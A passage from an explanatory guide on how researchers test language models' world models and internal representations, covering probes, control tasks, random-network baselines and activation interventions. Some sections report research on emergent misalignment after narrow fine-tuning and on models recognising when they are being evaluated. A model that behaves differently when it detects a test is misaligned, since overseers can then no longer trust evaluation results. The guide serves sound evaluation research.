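|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-path model did very well by ordinary standards, finding the shortest possible route for 97% of pairs of places that it had not seen together. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced each turn with a random legal one with 10% probability, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes almost every time despite these detours.

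They also reconstructed the street map that the random-walk model's routes implied. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. As a control, they took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the model's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors do not explain the flaws in the model's map.

The low scores of the shortest-path models are harder to interpret. Their training routes contained no legal but pointless turns, so the models may give such turns a very low probability whether or not they have learned that the street exists. In the noisy data, earlier turns also give evidence about which street lengths produced the route, so a good predictor should not treat all routes to the same intersection exactly alike. These explanations apply less well to the random-walk model, which still failed the compression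 test for half of the states.

Vafa and colleagues ran a version of the tests on eight language models from 2024 or earlier, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed. Its compression score was only 0.21, and the highest among the eight models was 0.53.

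Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that these scores depend on an arbitrary probability threshold, and they search for mistakes instead. They trained 24 chess models and had each play against an opponent that made only legal moves. At every turn, the opponent chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. The opponent succeeded if the model then played an illegal move.

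On ordinary games, the models with the largest training sets predicted legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. But an opponent trying to force an illegal move succeeded in 97% of attempts against one of them, which was trained on 10 million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, failing in just under 40% of attempts, but its failure rate rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random legal moves. Many of the 24 models also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the maximum in their training data, although the length of a game has little to do with which moves are legal.

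A single illegal move disproves the claim that a model always follows the rules of chess, but it does not show that the model lacks a representation of the board. A player who tracks the board imperfectly would also lose to an opponent that looks for mistakes.

### What a model learns from a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a model learns rather than how it performs its original task. A few examples always fit many rules, so how a learner generalises from them reveals which rules it favours, a preference called its inductive bias. A model that has learned a domain's structure should favour rules that depend on that structure. The paper's method, called an inductive-bias probe, uses only the model's outputs, unlike probes that are classifiers trained on activations.

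In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Specify the states that the model has supposedly learned, such as positions on a line.
2. Assign each state a 0 or a 1 at random, and make a small set of examples in which the correct output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples, and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with many random assignments (100 in the experiments), and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

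Two quantities summarise the comparison:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A model that always predicts 0 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between states at all, so a tester needs to measure both. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. On a line with five positions, a transformer that always predicted legal next steps scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The models tended to confuse positions with the same legal next steps, and made the same kind of error with Othello boards.

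In the best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits (20 billion tokens). It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have easily learned new quantities that depend on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. But after fine-tuning on small tasks of this kind, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

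They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. To find the law that the model's predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When a simple learner with access to the true state made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples. The failure therefore came from the transformer, not from the search or a lack of examples.

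A smaller experiment gave three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the orbits of five planets and the force at 10 of the 450 points on each orbit. Their estimates of the force at the remaining points were mostly poor. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to work out which law was relevant and then apply it.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbital failure partly to how the transformer received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, which made it hard to calculate distances and therefore forces. Liu and colleagues gave new transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would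 not build up.

When a transformer predicting a planet's motion was given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). This resembles the approach of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them, rather than Newton's. When the transformer was given only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the dimensions of the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. The version given 100 positions made better predictions.

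These results change how to interpret the original failure, because a model that fits ellipses has found real structure in the data, though not the structure Vafa and colleagues tested for. The inductive-bias probe can reject only a world model that the tester specifies, and a low score may also mean that brief fine-tuning failed to use a representation the model had. However, Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits and did not repeat the fine-tuning test. They showed that the force could be decoded from their short-memory model, but not that the model would apply Newton's law to a new task.

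### How scoring can create a result

A well-designed test can still produce a misleading number if the scoring is arbitrary. Gupta and colleagues studied this problem in research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers usually measure this by having another language model score each answer on two scales from 0 to 100, one for coherence and one for alignment with human values. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

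The misalignment rates that they found for identical answers varied because of two choices, the judge and the treatment of scores that fall exactly on a threshold:

| Judge | Threshold scores excluded | Threshold scores included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 12.9% |

For a model fine-tuned on legal data, changing the threshold from "below 30" to "30 or below" raised the rate from 27% to 42%. A simple remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gives each one, because the average rarely falls exactly on a threshold. With averaging, both rules gave 33%, but averaging does not make the judge more accurate. The standard prompt for judging alignment also includes the statement that the model "might be harmful for humans", which may influence the scores.

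The same experiments show why a misalignment rate needs a baseline. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on two harmless but odd datasets: 5,000 examples of unpopular taste in art, music and similar subjects, and 200 ordinary answers with a scatological theme. With the averaged scores, 5.88% and 4.52% of the models' coherent answers counted as misaligned. An earlier study had reported 4.01% after fine-tuning on deliberately harmful code. A rate of that size is weak evidence that the harmful content was responsible, because any unusual training data might have the same effect. To isolate the effect of the content, researchers should fine-tune the same model on harmless data and score both versions in the same way. Gupta and colleagues' own rates come from only eight questions, each asked 150 times, so they may not be typical of other conversations.

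Scores on tests with a single correct answer also vary with the test's settings. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the same model could score from near zero to about 90%, depending on choices such as the question format, the maximum answer length and whether the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking. These choices could also reverse the ranking of models.

### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

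Even consistent scores are of little use if a test has low construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures what it is named after. Bean and colleagues recruited 29 experts for a review of construct validity in 445 language-model benchmarks. They found that 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they were meant to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested. Only 53% had evidence of validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Gupta and colleagues found that, of the nine safety benchmarks in the review's data, four had no definition of their target and eight had no human baseline.

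Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, as an example. Its creators described it as useful for studying informal reasoning, but solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models do noticeably worse on new problems of the same type, which suggests that some of the originals had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

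The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. The AIME, a mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Similarly, if every Maxi story involves a hidden object, a high score supports a claim about beliefs about location. A general claim about theory of mind would need stories about other kinds of belief.

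### What a pass supports

Suppose that a model does well on the Maxi stories. The tester could report the result like this, with invented figures:

We tested the model on 400 stories about a moved object, 100 of each of the four types. In 94% of the stories (95% confidence interval: 91% to 96%), the model named the place where the character believed the object was. We counted only exact matches.

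None of the listed shortcuts can fully explain this result, since the best of them would score 75%. But the tester should also report the score for each type of story. An average of 94% could come from perfect scores on three types and 76% on the fourth, and a model with that pattern may be using a shortcut that usually works. The result also applies only to stories and prompts like those in the test. It may not predict behaviour outside tests at all if the model can recognise a test.

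Even a perfect score would not show how the model arrives at its answers. It might update a record of Maxi's belief as the story unfolds, or it might work out what he believes only when it reaches the question. Both processes could give the same answers to all 400 stories, but they should produce different activations when the model reads that the chocolate has moved, before it reaches the question.

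## Testing whether the information is present in the activations

A tester can test whether a model keeps a running record of Maxi's belief by training a probe to predict the belief from activations that precede the question. Probes take little compute to train, but they succeed so easily that even a network with random weights can seem to contain interesting information. Most of the work is therefore finding out why a probe succeeded.

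### Building a probe

In the set-up that Harding describes, the tester runs the model on labelled inputs, records the activation *h(s)* for each input *s*, trains a classifier on some of these activations and tests it on the rest. The model's weights stay fixed.

The inputs need as much care as the stories in a behavioural test. Suppose that the chocolate always starts in the blue cupboard and ends up in the green one. Maxi then believes "blue" whenever he was away, so a probe could succeed just by detecting his absence. Varying the starting place removes this shortcut:

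| Chocolate starts in | Maxi during the move | Maxi's belief |
|---|---|---|
| blue | away | blue |
| blue | watching | green |
| green | away | green |
| green | watching | blue |

With equal numbers of all four stories, neither the starting place nor Maxi's whereabouts predicts his belief on its own. Length and format need balancing too. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), probes used differences in format to distinguish benchmark questions from casual requests with nearly 100% accuracy. The researchers therefore matched the lengths of the texts and built a second training set in which both kinds of prompt appeared in both formats.

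Next, the tester chooses a layer and a token. In a model that processes text from left to right, the first token worth probing is the one where the story settles what Maxi believes. Probing too late can make the task trivial. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) reports 100% accuracy for Japanese honorifics in the first four layers when the probe came after the continuation that contained them, because the probe was simply detecting the words themselves. Scores can also change quickly from one token to the next. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.66 just before the model began its reasoning and 0.61 at the start of it. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Later in the reasoning, scores on two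 of the four benchmarks fell to near chance.

Testers usually try many layers and tokens, and the best of 100 probes will score well partly by luck. Testers should choose the layer and token on one set of data and report the probe's score on another.

The simplest common probe for a yes/no property is logistic regression, which computes

q(blue | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the direction *w* and the offset *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The test set must then contain new inputs, and near-copies of the training inputs do not count as new. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) handles this by keeping all trials based on the same passage on the same side of each split. For the Maxi stories, the test set should have its own names, objects and sentence templates.

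### From the probe's loss to bits of information

The probe's cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ *q*(correct label), measured in bits. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use it to estimate the mutual information I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*), the measure in Harding's first criterion. The expected loss has two parts:

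loss = H(*Z* | *h*) + (average gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones)

The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The loss is therefore at least H(*Z* | *h*), and

I(*Z*; *h*) ≥ H(*Z*) − loss

In the balanced Maxi stories, the belief is equally likely to be "blue" or "green", so H(*Z*) is 1 bit. If a probe has an expected loss of 0.3 bits, the activations contain at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits of information about the belief.

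Most software reports the loss in nats, which use natural logarithms, so the loss has to be converted to bits. A loss of 0.3 nats is 0.43 bits and shows only 0.57 bits of information. An overconfident probe can be right 95% of the time and still have a loss above 1 bit if it gives the correct label almost no probability in the other 5% of cases. The bound then provides no evidence that the information is present. The loss on a finite test set is only an estimate of the expected loss, so it needs a confidence interval.

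The bound works in only one direction, because a high loss may mean either that the information is missing or that the probe was too simple or had too few training examples. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on probing calls failure informative and success ambiguous, which overstates what a failed probe shows.

### The text already contains the answer

A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about Maxi's belief than the text does:

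I(*Z*; *h*) ≤ I(*Z*; *s*)

Pimentel and colleagues go further and argue that the two sides are equal if no two inputs produce exactly the same activation, because someone could then in principle work back from the activation to the text. They consider this assumption mild, since two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. The Maxi story determines what he believes, so the activation at the end of it contains the full 1 bit even if the model has never computed his belief. The same is true of a network with random weights.

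Their experiments show how much of a probe's success can come from the input. They estimated how much information BERT's activations contain about parts of speech in eleven languages, and compared this with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, which implies that the activations contain at least 3.38 bits of information, but the estimate for fastText was 3.22 bits. BERT had the higher estimate in only five of the eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT's estimate was higher in every language, but by at most 12%.

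In some languages, the estimated information was lower for BERT than for fastText. The true amount can't be lower, because anyone who can identify the word from BERT's activation can look up its fastText vector. The lower estimates came from imperfect probes and limited data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study the information's "ease of extraction" rather than whether it is present. Unlike the total information, ease of extraction depends on the probe, so researchers need ways to separate the probe's contribution from the model's.

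### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can achieve by memorisation. For a part-of-speech probe, they give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as a verb. No grammatical knowledge helps with this control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then compute

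selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested the method on ELMo, an older language model built from LSTMs. In its first layer after the word embeddings, three probes had almost the same accuracy but very different selectivity:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
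| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task but made memorisation much harder. Training on fewer examples also worked for parts of speech, and so did penalising large weights. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, did not reliably help.

Selectivity can also change which layer seems better. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). An untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6. By accuracy alone, the second layer seems barely better than the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and the untrained network than from the second layer,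 and that it helps a probe predict the part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language involves memorising many words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Activations carry word identity, which determines the random tag, so some of that success depends on how easily word identity can be read from the activations. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, and it is most useful for comparing probes or layers on the same task.

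The control task also guards against only one shortcut. If the stories in which Maxi believes "blue" happened to be longer, a probe could use story length on the real task but not on the control task, so selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore claims too much when it treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

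A good control preserves the shortcut that the tester suspects a probe of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising an early position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept the link between position and label but broke any other link between activation and label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

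### Measuring the effort with description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how difficult it is for a probe to predict labels from activations. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, she can use a probe to compress the labels. Bob needs the probe too, so the bits needed to describe it also count.

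In the "online" version, Alice never sends the probe itself. She sends the first small block of labels without compression. Both of them then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, and they repeat this with more and more data. For *t*₁ labels in the first block and *K* possible labels, the total length is

L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1)

where *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples gives a short code. One that reaches the same final accuracy only after seeing nearly all the data gives a long one. A second version of the method, which counts the cost of the probe's weights directly, gave similar results.

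On ELMo's word embeddings, a large probe was more accurate on the control task, which has random labels, than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%). Description length ranked the two tasks correctly, at 173,000 bits for the real labels and 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, while description length was never shorter for the control task.

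Voita and Titov also compared the trained ELMo with a version that had random weights above the embeddings. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the accuracies were close (97.8% and 95.7% in the first layer), but encoding the labels took 192,000 bits with the trained network and 294,000 with the random one. It took 462,000 bits with the embeddings alone. Even the random layers helped considerably, because they mixed in information from neighbouring words. Description length therefore shows a difference between the networks that is hard to see from accuracy, but a short code can still depend heavily on information already in the input. The totals also grow with the dataset, so they are comparable only when the labels are the same.

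### Linear and non-linear probes

Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on how much information the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang prefer selective probes, which are usually linear, because they want to know how far the model has already made that information easy to extract. Both recommendations are right, since they concern different quantities.

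Suppose that, when a model reads the Maxi stories, its activations have one direction for where the chocolate started and another for whether Maxi was away, but none for what he believes. No weighted sum of these two facts separates "blue" beliefs from "green" ones, so the loss of a linear probe cannot fall below 1 bit. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two facts and predict his belief perfectly. The activations do contain the information this probe uses, but the probe, not the model, computes the belief.

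One way to detect this is to train the same kind of non-linear probe to predict an irrelevant combination of facts, such as whether exactly one of the statements "the chocolate started in the blue cupboard" and "Maxi has a sister" is true. If the probe learns this combination as easily as it learns the belief, its success with the belief shows only that the activations contain the facts needed to work out the belief.

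But a linear probe may miss information that the model encodes non-linearly. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for how later layers could read an activation, and would restrict them to operations those layers could plausibly perform. The later layers of a transformer are non-linear, so this argument also allows some non-linear probes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

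*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) has examples of both problems. In five of 72 combinations of model and task, only a probe with a hidden layer could decode the information. The same type of probe also seemed to decode the colours of objects in all six models, with the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. But it scored 88% to 99% on the control task, so the colour result was not evidence that the activations contained information about colour.

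A non-linear probe is also useful when a linear one fails. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examined how CLIP, a model that links images with text, encodes descriptions of spatial relations. At the last layer, replacing a linear probe with a non-linear one raised the spatial score only from 0.07 to 0.09, while a linear probe given only word counts scored 0.36. The relation had probably been lost from that activation, since the more flexible probe also failed.

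It is therefore worth running both linear and non-linear probes with matched controls. If the linear probe does as well as the non-linear one, the information is available in a simple form. If only the non-linear probe succeeds, researchers should report that and leave open whether the model or the probe combined the information.

### Probing a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance results.

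Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, similarly tested a version of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then looked at the principal components of each layer, the directions along which its activations vary most. Some components correlated "significantly" (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance.

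The two results have different causes. At a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty unrelated components will pass by chance. A standard correction for multiple tests removes them, but Méloux and colleagues left it out on purpose. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because the information is present in the activations. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so the average activation reflects whether the text contains words such as "wonderful" or "dreadful".

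Their remedy is to run the whole analysis on *B* networks that lack the relevant mechanism, and count how often these null models do at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 null models the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. Testing several layers requires more. To allow for 12 layers by dividing the threshold of 0.05 by 12, a tester would need at least 239 null models. Méloux and colleagues used 100 in each of three experiments:

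| Property and model | Compared with a trivial baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | every layer far better | no layer significantly better |
| Part of speech, BERT | better | only the middle layers better, by a much smaller margin |
| Location of named places, Pythia-160m | far better | final layers better, by a smaller margin |

After this test, the sentiment finding no longer counted as evidence of something BERT had learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the experiment used only 1,000 sentences and the later layers outperformed the random networks by a wider margin.

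The other two findings became weaker but still held. In the geography experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone predicted the latitude and longitude of places with an R² of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 after the random layers but rose slightly after the trained layers. Most of the apparent map was therefore already in the embeddings.

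Probes on untrained networks do much worse when the property cannot be read from individual words. *Inside the Loop* (2026) probed small transformers that had to follow a chain of links from one item to the next. On an untrained network, the probes stayed within 0.008 of chance accuracy. A high score on the trained network is therefore good evidence that training produced the decodable information.

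### Which baseline answers which question

A random network is only one of many possible null models, and each rules out a different explanation:

| What the tester changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Could this procedure produce such a score when the labels are unrelated to the inputs? |
| Give each word a random label | How much could the probe achieve by memorising words? |
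| Shuffle labels within groups, such as position or length | Does the probe find anything beyond that cue? |
| Replace the trained probe with a random direction | Would almost any direction separate the two classes? |
| Replace the activations with random vectors | Can the probe succeed on noise? |
| Randomise all the weights | Does the score depend on training at all? |
| Randomise the layers but keep the embeddings | What do the layers add to the embeddings? |
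| Randomise one block of layers | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Use a partly trained model | When during training did the property become decodable? |
| Rotate the activations at random | Does the result depend on individual entries? |
| Train on word counts, length or another simple cue | Does the probe need the model's activations? |

Some of these tests are easy to pass. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) compares its probe with one trained on random vectors, which contain no information about the text, so beating them does not show what BERT adds. Randomly rotating the activations leaves an ordinary linear probe's performance unchanged, because the probe can learn a direction rotated in the same way. The rotation test is useful only for claims about particular entries, such as single neurons.

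*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used random directions as a control for probes that separate evaluation prompts from ordinary use. The random directions stayed near an AUC of 0.5 in all six models, while the trained directions reached at least 0.7. This shows the separation depends on the direction. But the two kinds of text came from different datasets, so the trained direction could still be separating them by format.

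Simple cues are often the hardest baseline for a probe to beat. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probed whether a model had seen enough of a video to answer a question about it. Since more evidence usually appears as a video goes on, the researchers compared the probe with a "stopwatch" baseline that used only the elapsed time. They also trained a probe on brightness, contrast and motion alone, which had an AUC between 0.58 and 0.66.

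For partly trained models, it helps to track selectivity (accuracy minus the score on a control task) instead of accuracy. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 properties through 19 stages of training in two Pythia models. They subtracted the control score at every stage so that they wouldn't mistake an improvement in recognising words for an improvement in grammar.

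A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as successful only if it significantly outperforms probes trained on shuffled labels, after correction for multiple tests, and its average score is at least 5% higher than theirs.

### Testing on new sources of data

Even a held-out test set usually comes from the same source as the training data and shares its quirks. A stricter test is to train the probe on several datasets and see whether it still works on another one.

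*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) shows why it matters to test probes that grade the language level of learners' essays on a new collection of essays. Exams set different topics at different levels, so a probe can predict the level from the topic instead of the writer's ability. Splitting one collection into training and test sets preserves this link between topic and level, which a new collection may break.

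The drop in performance on new data varies widely. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), probes for the intent behind a prompt had an AUC of 0.998 on familiar sources, but the best type averaged 0.918 across 29 datasets not used in training. Probes for a model's uncertainty did much worse in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026). With one exception, none of them beat a simple baseline that needed no training when tested on new data.

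*RepBench* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on 94 properties in 12 models, with at least two independent benchmarks for each property. Logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.81 on unseen benchmarks, about the same as taking the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The paper also split each property's benchmarks into two halves and tried to match each half with its partner among the 94 candidates. Matching by activations was correct 12.0% of the time and matching by word counts 10.1%, against about 1% by chance. The activations therefore contained some information that transferred between benchmarks, but word counts captured most of it.

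If a probe also works on data from a new source, it is less likely to be relying on a shortcut, although two datasets can share the same shortcut. A failure to transfer does not show that the property is absent from the new activations, because a probe trained on the new source might find it along another direction. In that case, the claim would have to be narrower.

### What a probing report should contain

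At a minimum, readers need to know:

- the model, the property, and how the tester produced and balanced the labels
- the layer and token, how many others the tester tried, and how they chose between them
- the type and size of the probe, and whether a linear and a non-linear probe agreed
- the loss in bits and the accuracy on separate test data, with confidence intervals and the variation between training runs
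- the scores of the same procedure on a control task, on untrained networks and on the most obvious simple cue
- the score on at least one new source of data, or a statement that nobody has tested this

A tester reporting on the Maxi stories might then write, "In stories with two cupboards, Maxi's believed location is linearly decodable from layer 18 at the end of the sentence about the move." *Case Study* recommends similar wording, "linearly decodable from layer L on this dataset", in place of "the model represents X". The narrower wording doesn't imply that later layers use the information. The tester can find out whether they do only by changing the information.

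## Testing whether the model uses the information

A tester can check whether later layers use the belief that a probe reads from layer 18 by changing the activation there while the model runs and seeing whether the answer changes. This is an experiment, which puts it on the second rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, but editing an activation usually changes more than one thing.

### Three ways to change an activation

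Suppose a direction, given by the unit vector *r*, separates stories in which Maxi believes "blue" from stories in which he believes "green". The dot product *r* · *h* gives the position of the activation *h* along this direction.

Ablation removes whatever the activation contains along *r*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*) *r*

If the model relies on this information, ablating it should make the model's answers about Maxi's belief worse. Ablation therefore tests whether the information is necessary for those answers. Testers can also ablate a whole component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zeros or with an average.

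Activation patching uses two runs. In story A, Maxi is away while someone moves the chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one, and the model answers "blue". In story B he watches the move, and the model answers "green". The tester records the layer-18 activation from story A and inserts it while the model processes story B. If the answer switches to "blue", the patched activation was sufficient to change it, with the rest of the network still working on story B. A common measure is

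share restored = (patched score − score for B) / (score for A − score for B)

If the score is the log-odds of "blue" over "green", with values of 4 for story A, −4 for story B and 2 after the patch, the share is 6/8, or 75%. Patching from B into A is closer to a test of necessity, because it shows whether the model still answers "blue" when this location holds the wrong information. But a patch copies the whole activation, so it would also change the answer if layer 18 held only the starting place and Maxi's whereabouts, and a later layer computed his belief from them.

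Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

*h*′ = *h* + α*r*

Steering doesn't cleanly test either necessity or sufficiency. A strong push along a direction in the model's activations may change the answer even if the model doesn't use that direction in ordinary runs. If a push fails to change the answer, the tester may just have chosen the wrong direction. Steering does show whether someone can control the output in this way, which may be all an engineer needs to know.

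### Harding's ideal interventions

Harding describes what a perfect experiment would do. Her first intervention removes the information about one property and leaves everything else alone. Since nobody knows exactly how later layers read an activation, she defines the edit *a* by its effect on all the probes that could plausibly stand in for them:

- H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*)) for every such probe *g* of the property *Z*, so that each becomes less certain about *Z*
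- D(*g*(*h*) ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0 for every such probe *g* of any other property, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so that its predictions stay almost the same

If this edit makes the output worse, the model was using the information about *Z*.

Her second intervention corrects the information in the activation, moving the probes' predictions towards the true value, again without disturbing other properties. If this improves the output, as it should when BERT has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, that is evidence that the activation misrepresented the property.

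It is hard to edit one property in a model's representations without changing others. Harding imagines BERT completing "The man with the children [MASK] at us", where it correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the difference disappears. But the same edit might have damaged the information about which noun is the subject, which would have the same effect on the verb.

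Such side effects are hard to avoid because directions overlap. If the directions for two properties have a cosine similarity of 0.5, ablating one shifts the activation half as far along the other as along the first. An activation with 4,000 entries has room for at most 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, so if it carries information about more than 4,000 properties, some of their directions must overlap.

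Researchers can't check every other property, so Harding suggests choosing those that feature in some plausible explanation of the behaviour. For the Maxi stories, these would include where the chocolate is now, where it started and whether Maxi was present. Harding also suggests training several probes for each property and making the smallest edit that works. A random edit of the same size shows how much disturbance to expect from any change. If two properties always occur together in the data, there may be no fact about which of them the activation represents.

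The available methods only approximate these ideals. Patching from another input assumes that the model represented that input correctly, which is doubtful when the aim is to explain a mistake. Methods that remove information with linear probes can leave behind information that a non-linear probe can recover.

### Information that is present but unused

Two papers from 2021 gave strong evidence that a model can represent information without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander et al.) trained models to compare sentences, using data in which a grammatical property, such as verb tense, could not help. Probes could still recover the property with accuracy well above chance.

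Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe to detect it, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until linear probes failed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. How easily a probe could decode a property was a poor guide to how much removing it hurt BERT's predictions.

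The same problem has returned with latent reasoning models, which carry out intermediate steps in their activations instead of writing them down. Earlier researchers had decoded what looked like a search through several possible paths from these "latent thoughts". Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained versions of GPT-2 small with two such methods, Coconut and CODI. They also trained a control with the same curriculum as Coconut but with fixed, learned tokens in place of the thoughts that the model feeds back into itself. The control showed the same search-like pattern. They then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy on two tasks:

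| Model | Following links in a graph: with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic: with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
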